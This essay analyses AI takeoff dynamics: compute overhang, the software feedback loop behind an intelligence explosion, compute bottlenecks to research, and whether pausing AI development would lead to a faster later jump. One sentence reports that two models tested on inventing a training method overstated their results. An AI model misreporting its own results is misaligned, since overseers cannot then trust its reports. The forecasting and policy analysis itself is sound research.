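| Possible source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
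| Better training data | 8 |

If these guesses are right, seven years of work on algorithms and using the chips well made training only 12.5 times cheaper. Byrnes concludes that people quickly get close to the most efficient version of a method, given the data and hardware they have. He associates this view with Christiano and uses it to argue for a sudden takeoff. If the new algorithm needs little data or compute, researchers could test changes even faster and would soon run out of improvements.

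Byrnes calls this weak evidence and writes that he is no expert on language models. It is also limited as an argument against Greenblatt, because the table counts only ways to reach GPT-2's performance more efficiently. Byrnes lists long reasoning, learning from human feedback and tool use as important advances that don't show up as efficiency. Reasoning models arrived about seven years after the transformer, and they made language models much more useful. Greenblatt points out that the core of a modern language model might fit in a 30-page guide, yet took years of research to develop.

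#### The range of human ability

Greenblatt also disputes the AlphaZero comparison. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from ordinary to champion level, partly because people kept improving them with human games and rules of thumb. AlphaZero was much faster, but he estimates that even its progress from a skilled player to one far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times as much compute.

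Greenblatt measures this in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people differ. A player two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of players, and he puts a strongly superhuman player at 7.5. He estimates that in Go, ten times the compute added two to four standard deviations. For AI systems that match top human experts, he expects the same increase in compute to add about 1.2. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute, far more than a developer could free up by reassigning its chips.

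Greenblatt therefore puts the probability of Byrnes's most extreme scenario at about 3%. In that scenario, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. His estimate excludes cases where others are deliberately holding back. He gives a smaller jump a higher probability, with about a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress will happen before AI can do all AI research. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

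Greenblatt also counts the enormous investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, since gradualists had more reason to expect it. He thinks it favours their view by about two to one. That would lower a 50% credence in a sudden takeoff to about 33%, and a 90% credence only to 82%. The ratio seems about right, because investment in language models is weak evidence about whether an algorithm that needs less compute also exists.

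Greenblatt's argument is stronger because he names a specific bottleneck, while Byrnes's short timetable depends on several guesses all being right.

 

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

If such a powerful algorithm exists, it is odd that nobody has found it, given how much money it would make. Byrnes conceded that late and sudden breakthroughs are rare where the rewards are this large, but gave a few examples, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Nobody had proved it, despite a $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame, but Byrnes thought a proof might still turn out to be elegant in hindsight.

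On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which independent mathematicians verified the next day with several proof checkers. Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

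The proof doesn't undermine Byrnes's general point. The problem went unsolved for 167 years and still had a solution, so decades of failure to find the brain's algorithm don't show that there is nothing to find. But the proof is not elegant so far, though someone may find a shorter one. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

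The proof is stronger evidence against Byrnes's view of language models. In 2025 he expected them to remain research aids, comparable to a search engine or a programming library, but one supplied a crucial step in this proof, which a search engine doesn't do. In mid-2026, before the proof, he argued that mathematicians could take in language models' results much as one learns a stranger's name, by fitting a new fact into what they already know. Nobody can yet read this proof, so that argument is hard to apply to it.

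The proof doesn't resolve his main doubt, which is whether language models can work things out over long periods without people to direct them. He thinks they can't, and so couldn't, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue. Alpöge chose the direction of the search, and Lean could check every step. Someone running a company has neither kind of help, so the proof doesn't settle whether language models can reach superintelligence.

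Language models might find the new algorithm themselves, which matters more for premise 4. If Byrnes is right that each experiment needs only a few chips, a developer could have thousands of agents test thousands of ideas at once. Weaker systems would then have used the spare compute first, to search for their successor. That fits Christiano's picture of the years before Byrnes's jump, but it could also make the jump come sooner. Byrnes is not sure it matters whether humans or language models make the discovery, because the world would face the same dangerous system afterwards.

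### How reasoning models used their spare compute

Reasoning models are a real example of a new method that started with little compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the large improvement from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to a new kind of training rather than to a large increase in training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, while leading labs often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model.

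Developers therefore had far more compute than the method was using. Four months after o1, OpenAI released o3, which it said had used ten times as much training compute as o1, almost certainly meaning the compute for reasoning training. The new model was much better at mathematics, science and programming.

In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025), Josh You examined how long such growth could last. Few developers had published figures, so he used R1 as his example, which performed about as well as o1. Its reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, more than 160 times as much. Compute for reasoning training could grow tenfold every few months only until it matched those runs. After that, it could grow no faster than total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year.

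On these figures, the surplus would last about 11 months if compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every four months and compute for the largest training runs grew fourfold a year. After that, the next tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of four. Josh You thought progress might slow at that point too, though he said better data and algorithms could keep it going. He also warned that developers might run out of suitable training problems, and that the gains might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

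Growth in compute for reasoning training did slow down. If that compute had kept growing tenfold every four months from R1's release in January 2025, it would have been 100,000 times larger by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That would be 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 60 times the estimate for all of GPT-6 Astra's training. Nobody outside the labs knows how much of GPT-6 Astra's training was reinforcement learning. One guess, from the discussion below Byrnes's post on imitative learning, is about 20% for recent models. At that share, GPT-6 Astra's reinforcement learning would have used roughly 300 times as much compute as R1's.

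Progress didn't slow when growth in compute did, at least in mathematics, where the most striking results came in the autumn of 2026. So either better methods and data made up for the slower growth, or developers got more out of longer thinking and larger teams of agents.

This history partly supports both sides. A new method did leave a large gain unused, because earlier models could not have used compute for a kind of training that did not exist yet. Premise 4 was true of reasoning training for about a year. But people saw the gain arrive through a series of better models, and rivals quickly caught up. Nvidia and Microsoft trained reasoning models partly on examples written by R1 and o3-mini, and their own reinforcement learning took less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

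Byrnes could fairly reply that he never had this kind of change in mind, since reasoning models start from ordinary language models. His algorithm would also start with far more room to grow. The compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 47,000 times the 2 × 10²² FLOP he thinks would be enough for a human-level system, compared with a gap of 170 times for reasoning training. At the pace from o1 to o3, developers would need about 19 months to scale up 47,000-fold, and they would probably release or at least test several weaker versions on the way. A developer that already had the chips could try to make the whole increase in one three-month run, if the algorithm works well on a large cluster. But OpenAI also had much more compute than o1's training needed, and it still scaled up by a factor of ten first.

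## Whether better software can keep progress going on fixed hardware

A developer can move each of its chips to a new system only once, so spare compute gives a one-off gain. Progress could continue if the copies of the system running on those chips do AI research and find ways to run the system on fewer chips or train a better successor. The same hardware then supports more research, which can lead to further improvements. This software feedback loop is why some researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which years of AI progress happen within months.

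Each software improvement lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are usually harder to find. Whether progress accelerates or fades depends on which effect is larger.

### The condition for speeding up

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with a formula that economists use for technological progress in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

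A is the quality of the software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. E is research effort, measured as the number of equally good researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, doubling it makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality takes a team of fixed size twice as long as the one before.

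Once AI does all the research, effort depends on the software. Software that is twice as efficient to run supports twice as many copies on the same chips, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this and dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each time software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies this rate by 2 to the power λ, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2 to the power β, so the rate rises if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, keeps a steady pace if r is exactly 1, and continues but slows down if r is below 1.

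In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion assume sustained, accelerating growth without enough evidence. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. In the best-known example, Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

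But r was high in that example, at about 5. Effort rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings, while density doubled about twenty times. (Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment, so r for researchers alone would be lower.) Better chips did not supply a matching number of new engineers, so chip design didn't explode. Ideas can get much harder to find without stopping the loop, as long as each improvement adds enough researchers.

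Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing behind it. In chess, for example, exponentially more computing has brought roughly steady gains in playing strength. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the usual chess rating is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

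Neither scale measures how much research a better system would do. If software needs less compute to run, E = kA follows from counting copies. But when it needs less compute to train, the gain is a more capable system, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that its research output rises in proportion. They call this assumption "potentially questionable", so Thorstad's objection still applies to that case.

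### Estimates of r and the 17-month calculation

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r from historical data, using the number of people publishing in a field to represent research effort. According to Chan and colleagues, its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide. The range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the ranges for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38, so the data are consistent with a loop that fades.

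Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes progress 1.31 times as fast, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency.

| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Total gain in software | Speed of progress afterwards |
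|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2-fold | 1.3 times the starting speed |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8-fold | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32-fold | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128-fold | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512-fold | 11.4 times |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the pattern continued, software would become infinitely good before the end of the 19th month, so the formula must fail at some point. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits.

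The result also depends on the sizes of λ and β, not just on r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last. Progress would then take about 32 months to become ten times as fast, and software would have to improve about 130,000-fold in that time, compared with about 370-fold in the original calculation.

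However, the calculation starts at today's speed, although automation could suddenly add a very large workforce. If λ is only 0.8 and β is still 1.01, r is 0.79 and each doubling takes 16% longer than the last. Starting from today's speed, nine doublings would take about six and a half years. If the new copies made research five times as fast from the first day, the same nine doublings would take about 16 months. An r below 1 therefore rules out lasting acceleration but still allows a very large gain in a short time, though most of the speed would then come from the spare compute rather than the loop.

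### Past gains came with growing compute

The main reason to distrust these estimates of r is that software improved while compute was also growing, and some of the gains, such as those from the transformer, depended on that growth. Chan and colleagues therefore expect r to be lower on fixed hardware than in the historical data.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which AI capability depends on software quality A and training compute T as follows:

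$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. If both then grow tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold. Dividing out the tenfold growth in compute leaves a tenfold gain that seems to come from software, but the better software would have added nothing if T had stayed at 100. Real software depends less on scale than this, but nobody knows how much less.

Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use. Counting researchers also misses the value of having better ones. But an estimate for language models that counts only papers about language leaves out useful ideas from other fields, and this can make the estimate of r too high or too low.

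The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that can improve only one of two necessary processes. If each process uses half of the compute, reducing one's use to almost nothing only halves the total. Some improvements also have little room to grow. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's possible speed can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part AI can't improve holds it back. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, likewise warns that gains over a few generations do not necessarily imply sustained acceleration.

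Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. A shortage may matter less for AI research than for most other work, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves.

### Experiments need chips too

The formula for r includes researchers but leaves out the compute they need for experiments. Researchers usually can't tell whether a training method works without trying it, and fixed hardware limits how much they can try. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher have risen far more slowly than token use, as one would expect if chips for experiments were scarce.

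How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Researchers with more time can plan an experiment more carefully, run it on a smaller model or stop it early when it is clearly failing. Economists measure this kind of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is roughly the percentage by which a developer raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages.

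If σ is above 1, extra researchers can keep speeding up progress on fixed compute. If it is below 1, progress has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are and however good they are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what explosive growth on fixed hardware would require in each case:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
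|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r, multiplied by labour's share of research spending, is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

The last condition is hard to believe, because it would let even a fixed team of humans produce an explosion. The middle condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute made up about two thirds of OpenAI's research costs in 2024. That leaves one third for labour, which reduces their estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. At those values the loop would fade, even though compute set no maximum speed.

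#### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's research compute per employee changed as wages and the price of compute changed.

The first version counts compute directly. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and researchers are good substitutes, and a software-driven explosion looks possible.

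The second version counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

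Neither answer deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption may also be far off, since Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for other research in 2024 as for its final training runs.

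#### How high the ceiling might be

Tom Davidson replies to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates how fast progress could become with unlimited AI researchers and today's compute, assuming that labour and compute matter equally to research. The right-hand column below repeats his calculation with compute weighted at two thirds, in line with OpenAI's 2024 costs.

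| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed, equal weights | Maximum speed, two thirds for compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's | 1.5 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 1.00 | No maximum | No maximum |

Estimates from the rest of the economy mostly fall between about 0.45 and 0.87. Researchers at Epoch AI had used one of them, 0.7 for American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon stop. Davidson thinks such figures are a poor guide to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed about twofold, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also compare more workers with fewer, rather than brilliant or very fast workers with ordinary ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers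 was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee.

He also finds it hard to believe that the maximum speedup in progress is less than tenfold, or even thirtyfold, because unlimited researchers of superhuman ability could improve every part of the software, design much better experiments and get more information from small ones. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

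In that range, the bottleneck appears late. With equal weights and a thousand times as much AI labour, progress would be about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if it is 1. With 100,000 times as much labour, the figures are 20 and 316. But if compute has a weight of two thirds and σ is 0.83, progress could become at most eight times as fast, which Davidson considers implausible. He could answer that σ must then be higher, but that argument would rest on his judgement about the maximum speed, not on a measurement of σ.

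He also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability on the same chips. Sceptics answer that labs need to test ideas near the size of their largest models. Better algorithms make those experiments more productive, but they do the same for the full training run, so the number of experiments near that size stays the same.

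Davidson replies that progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though such experiments became much scarcer because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is good evidence that labs can learn a lot from relatively small experiments. But the labs' total research compute and staff grew rapidly in those years, which may have made up for the scarcity. Small experiments would also have undervalued the transformer.

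Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that developers could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That increase would take more than six years at the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate for software. A smaller acceleration is presumably more likely and would still be very important.

### The time between rounds of research

The formula for r also treats progress as continuous, with every improvement immediately speeding up the search for the next. Real improvements come in rounds. Researchers have an idea, test it, and perhaps train a new model, and the better model starts work only after these steps are done. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

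He illustrates its importance with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the new machines, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, and so on. The doublings take four years in total, after which computers would be infinitely fast. This result depends entirely on the rounds shrinking towards zero. If no round can be shorter than three months and each doubles capability, growth settles at 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

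A delay can make a big difference much earlier than that. In the 17-month calculation, the last doubling takes about half a month, while a frontier training run can take three months. If every improvement took three months to reach the AI researchers and everything else stayed the same, progress after 17 months would be only a little over twice as fast as at the start, instead of ten times as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) says that the delay itself becomes limiting as research speeds up.

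Some improvements don't need a training run. A more efficient way of running the existing model can reach every copy within a day, and an agent can take just seconds to rewrite the program that manages its work. But Ord expects the quickest kinds of improvement to run out soon if the model stays the same. The slower kinds would then determine how fast progress continues, so he suggests requiring developers to report how long their rounds of pre-training and reinforcement learning take.

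He therefore expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens the rounds, continue at a high but steady rate once they can't get much shorter, and finally level off. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

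### Evidence from AI systems doing research

Tests can show whether AI is getting better at the parts of research that save compute. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

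This result is the most direct evidence for Davidson's view that better thinking can replace experiments. If it carried over to a lab's real work, the lab could learn as much from its current chips as its researchers would from 2.3 times as many. But such gains have a limit, because even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments. The tasks were also much smaller than the problem of choosing what to put into a frontier training run.

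Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested something closer to invention by asking models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

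Models also struggle to judge research proposals before anyone has tried them. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, which experienced researchers labelled. Other researchers would agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model in the original test, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

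Together, these results suggest that AI is already good at using experiments to solve a problem someone has set, but much weaker at finding a new method or choosing a research direction. A loop could run for a while on the first ability by making existing methods more efficient, but it would probably need the second as well to continue through many doublings.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how strong the whole loop is now. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one extra point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. They assume software quality grows in proportion to research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year. Progress would then keep accelerating on its own if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

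Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still hard to distinguish from zero. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point compounds to fourfold over 16 points, while the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold boost. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor.

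However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists who made the estimate wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The newest models may already be adding more than 9% a point, but only the labs have the data to check.

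## Whether pausing AI development stores up a faster jump

People have mostly used the overhang argument to oppose pausing AI development. Suppose governments stop developers from training more capable models for a few years, while manufacturers keep improving chips and companies keep buying them. When the pause ends, developers could train a much larger model straight away, and society would have little time to adapt or to check that the model was safe. Some people have concluded that it would be safer to build capable AI early, before so much hardware piles up.

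Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this case in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), writing that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They thought an early arrival would more likely lead to "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", which would leave more time to solve safety problems through experience. But he also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to slow the growth of training compute.

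One reader was puzzled by Altman's reasoning, because if AGI arrives soon, developers will not yet have scaled up training as far as they could. The reader is right about one kind of overhang, the room for a larger training run. Davidson's estimates suggest that ordinary delay uses up this room. During a pause, developers stop using it up while hardware keeps improving, so Altman's reasoning works better against pausing than against simply taking longer.

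A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. Garrison Lovely, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), objected that more chips would increase the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise $7 trillion, but added in a later comment that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. The criticism is fair, but it bears on Altman's sincerity rather than on whether a pause would lead to a faster jump.

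Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the argument itself in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that scarce compute would not keep the transition slow, because an AI that needed a large part of the world's hardware might be smart enough to find much more efficient algorithms and better chip designs. They note that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about 100 watts. At that rate, Colossus 2's computing equipment uses as much power as 9.5 million people. This shows that far more efficient designs are possible, but not how long an AI would take to find one. That depends on how strong the software feedback loop is.

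They also reply that building AI early doesn't avoid a surplus of compute, because whenever a system is built, the cluster that trained it is then free to run copies of it. But a pause could make the surplus bigger, and governments deciding whether to pause need to know by how much.

### A three-year pause in numbers

In a hypothetical example, governments ban frontier training for three years when the largest training run has used 10²⁷ FLOP. The computing power of the world's AI chips triples every year, which is the current rate according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). Better algorithms make training 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. When the ban ends, the leading developer starts a run as long as its last one, on the same share of the world's chips.

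That share now provides 27 times as much compute, and better algorithms multiply its value by 43. The first run after the pause therefore has about 1,160 times the effective compute of the last run before it. The table shows how this multiple changes with what else happens during or after the pause:

| What happens to chips | Algorithm research stops | It continues at half pace | It continues at full pace |
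|---|---|---|---|
| The stock keeps tripling every year | 27 | 180 | 1,160 |
| Weaker demand slows growth to 1.5-fold a year | 3.4 | 22 | 145 |
| Factories stop making AI chips | 1 | 6.5 | 43 |
| The stock keeps tripling, but a cap holds the first run to 3 times the old size | 3 | 20 | 130 |

Based on Ho and colleagues' average, 27 times the compute gives about as much progress as a year at the 2025 rate, and 1,160 times gives as much as a little over two years. The extra chips could also run more copies, so a cluster that could run 145,000 copies of the old model could run 3.9 million after growing 27-fold.

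Even in the worst case, developers only catch up to where they would have been without a pause. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100 times the effective compute of the last run. Developers would reach it in about two years without a pause, or in three years plus training time with a pause and a full catch-up. The pause would delay the system by more than a year, but developers would skip the year they would otherwise have spent working with systems between 10 and 100 times the old level. If a dangerous system needs 10,000 times the effective compute, it arrives after about four years either way, and the pause only removes most of the intermediate steps.

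#### Would companies keep buying chips?

The top row assumes that a ban on training would not affect demand for chips. The 2023 LessWrong post *Against argument from overhang risk* disputes this. It predicts that a pause would also reduce investment in chip research, factories and data centres, and that fewer people would enter the field. Since developers need all of these, they could not quickly make up the lost progress. A commenter replied that customers would keep using existing models and that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for video games.

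Current evidence supports both sides. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an H100 rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, so customers want more compute than they can get. But a training ban would also free some of labs' research chips, which customers could rent instead of new ones. Wiblin also estimates that the industry is investing about $600 billion in AI in 2026 and needs about $600 billion in yearly revenue for that investment to pay off, far more than it earns today. Investors who were counting on better models to bring in that revenue would probably cut back. Growth in the stock of chips would then fall somewhere between the first two rows of the table.

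The same commenter calculated a much bigger jump. Three generations of Nvidia graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, would give 64 times the compute for the same money. Algorithmic progress at the same pace would raise this to 4,096 times, and doubling the budget every year would raise it to about 32,000. The hardware figure is far too high. Nvidia brings out a new generation about every two years, and according to Wiblin, the cost of compute has fallen only about 30% a year over the past decade. At that rate, the total would be about 1,500 times instead of 32,000. The budget assumption is also doubtful, because developers would have to keep planning to spend more on training runs that the law forbids.

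#### Algorithms and caps

Stopping chip production would not prevent a jump if research continued, because three years of better algorithms could still add a factor of 43. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, which would compound over three years to between 27-fold and 216,000-fold. A pause would probably slow this progress, because some algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs, but nobody knows by how much.

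A cap on training size after the pause has the same weakness. Regulators would count FLOP, but each FLOP would provide 43 times as much effective compute as before. To keep the first new system to three times the old effective compute, they would have to cap the run at about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 7% of the size that was legal before the pause. Developers would surely resist a cap that made their runs smaller just as the ban was ending.

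### How the pause ends

The calculation assumes that governments lift the ban all at once and that developers can catch up in a single training run. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts treats both assumptions as uncertain. If a limit on training stays in force and nobody can evade it, it doesn't matter how large a model developers could otherwise train. The danger comes from the limit ending suddenly, which could happen if the law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival country's breakthrough.

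Stein-Perlman therefore advises governments to plan what will follow a ceiling before they impose one. They could require safety audits of large training runs, or raise the ceiling gradually. In the example, a ceiling that rose threefold a year would never close the 27-fold gap if the compute available from chips also kept growing threefold a year. If the ceiling rose ninefold a year, developers would close the gap in three years. Progress would still be faster than before the pause, but compute would grow ninefold each year instead of jumping 27-fold at once.

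Full catch-up is also unlikely because each generation of AI models helps developers build the next. Better models bring in revenue, investment, skilled staff and user data, and they speed up research. A developer that could not release better models for three years would miss much of this. Its staff would also be out of practice and might well need several smaller training runs before a large one, which would spread the catch-up over a year or more.

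The harm from a fast catch-up depends on how quickly AI would have improved without a pause. *Against argument from overhang risk* points out that safety researchers lose time to a jump only if developers use up the overhang faster than they would otherwise have passed through the same levels. If the last stage before superintelligence would have taken two years, researchers lose no time when the catch-up also takes two years. If it takes only a few months, they lose most of their time to study systems close to the dangerous level, which Stein-Perlman considers especially valuable.

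### Paused technologies in the past

If pauses often lead to sudden progress afterward, the history of other technologies should show it. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database with 135 entries and 21 detailed case studies. It looked for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid catch-up driven by better components, and found no clear example.

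The land speed record came closest to showing a faster jump after an outside interruption. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to war production, and did not resume in earnest until a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Optical cables fit the expected pattern of a pause and then a jump better, but their pause had a technical cause, because engineers needed to make three changes at once before the next generation would work.

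A commenter on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* suggested naval treaties as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 limited warship building, but aircraft kept improving, and during the Second World War the United States rapidly built a huge fleet of aircraft carriers. The researcher checked and found something like an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for other great powers. The figures were unreliable, in places by a factor of ten, and the war explains the shipbuilding at least as well as the end of the treaties does.

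AI Impacts gives several reasons why overhang might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms), and a year later they replaced the halt with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talent, and reduces demand for the components that would have to keep improving for an overhang to build up.

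This is good evidence that a pause is not usually followed by a sudden, complete restart, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after such a restart. Very few technologies in the search were paused by outside forces, had components that kept improving, and were then free to resume. The land speed record met all three conditions, and it did jump. Compute also improves AI more directly than most components improve the products that use them. So the search justifies AI Impacts' view that a jump shouldn't be the default expectation, but it gives little reason to rule one out if a training ban expires overnight with the chips still in place.

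### What recent proposals would do about chips and algorithms

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of AI progress, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

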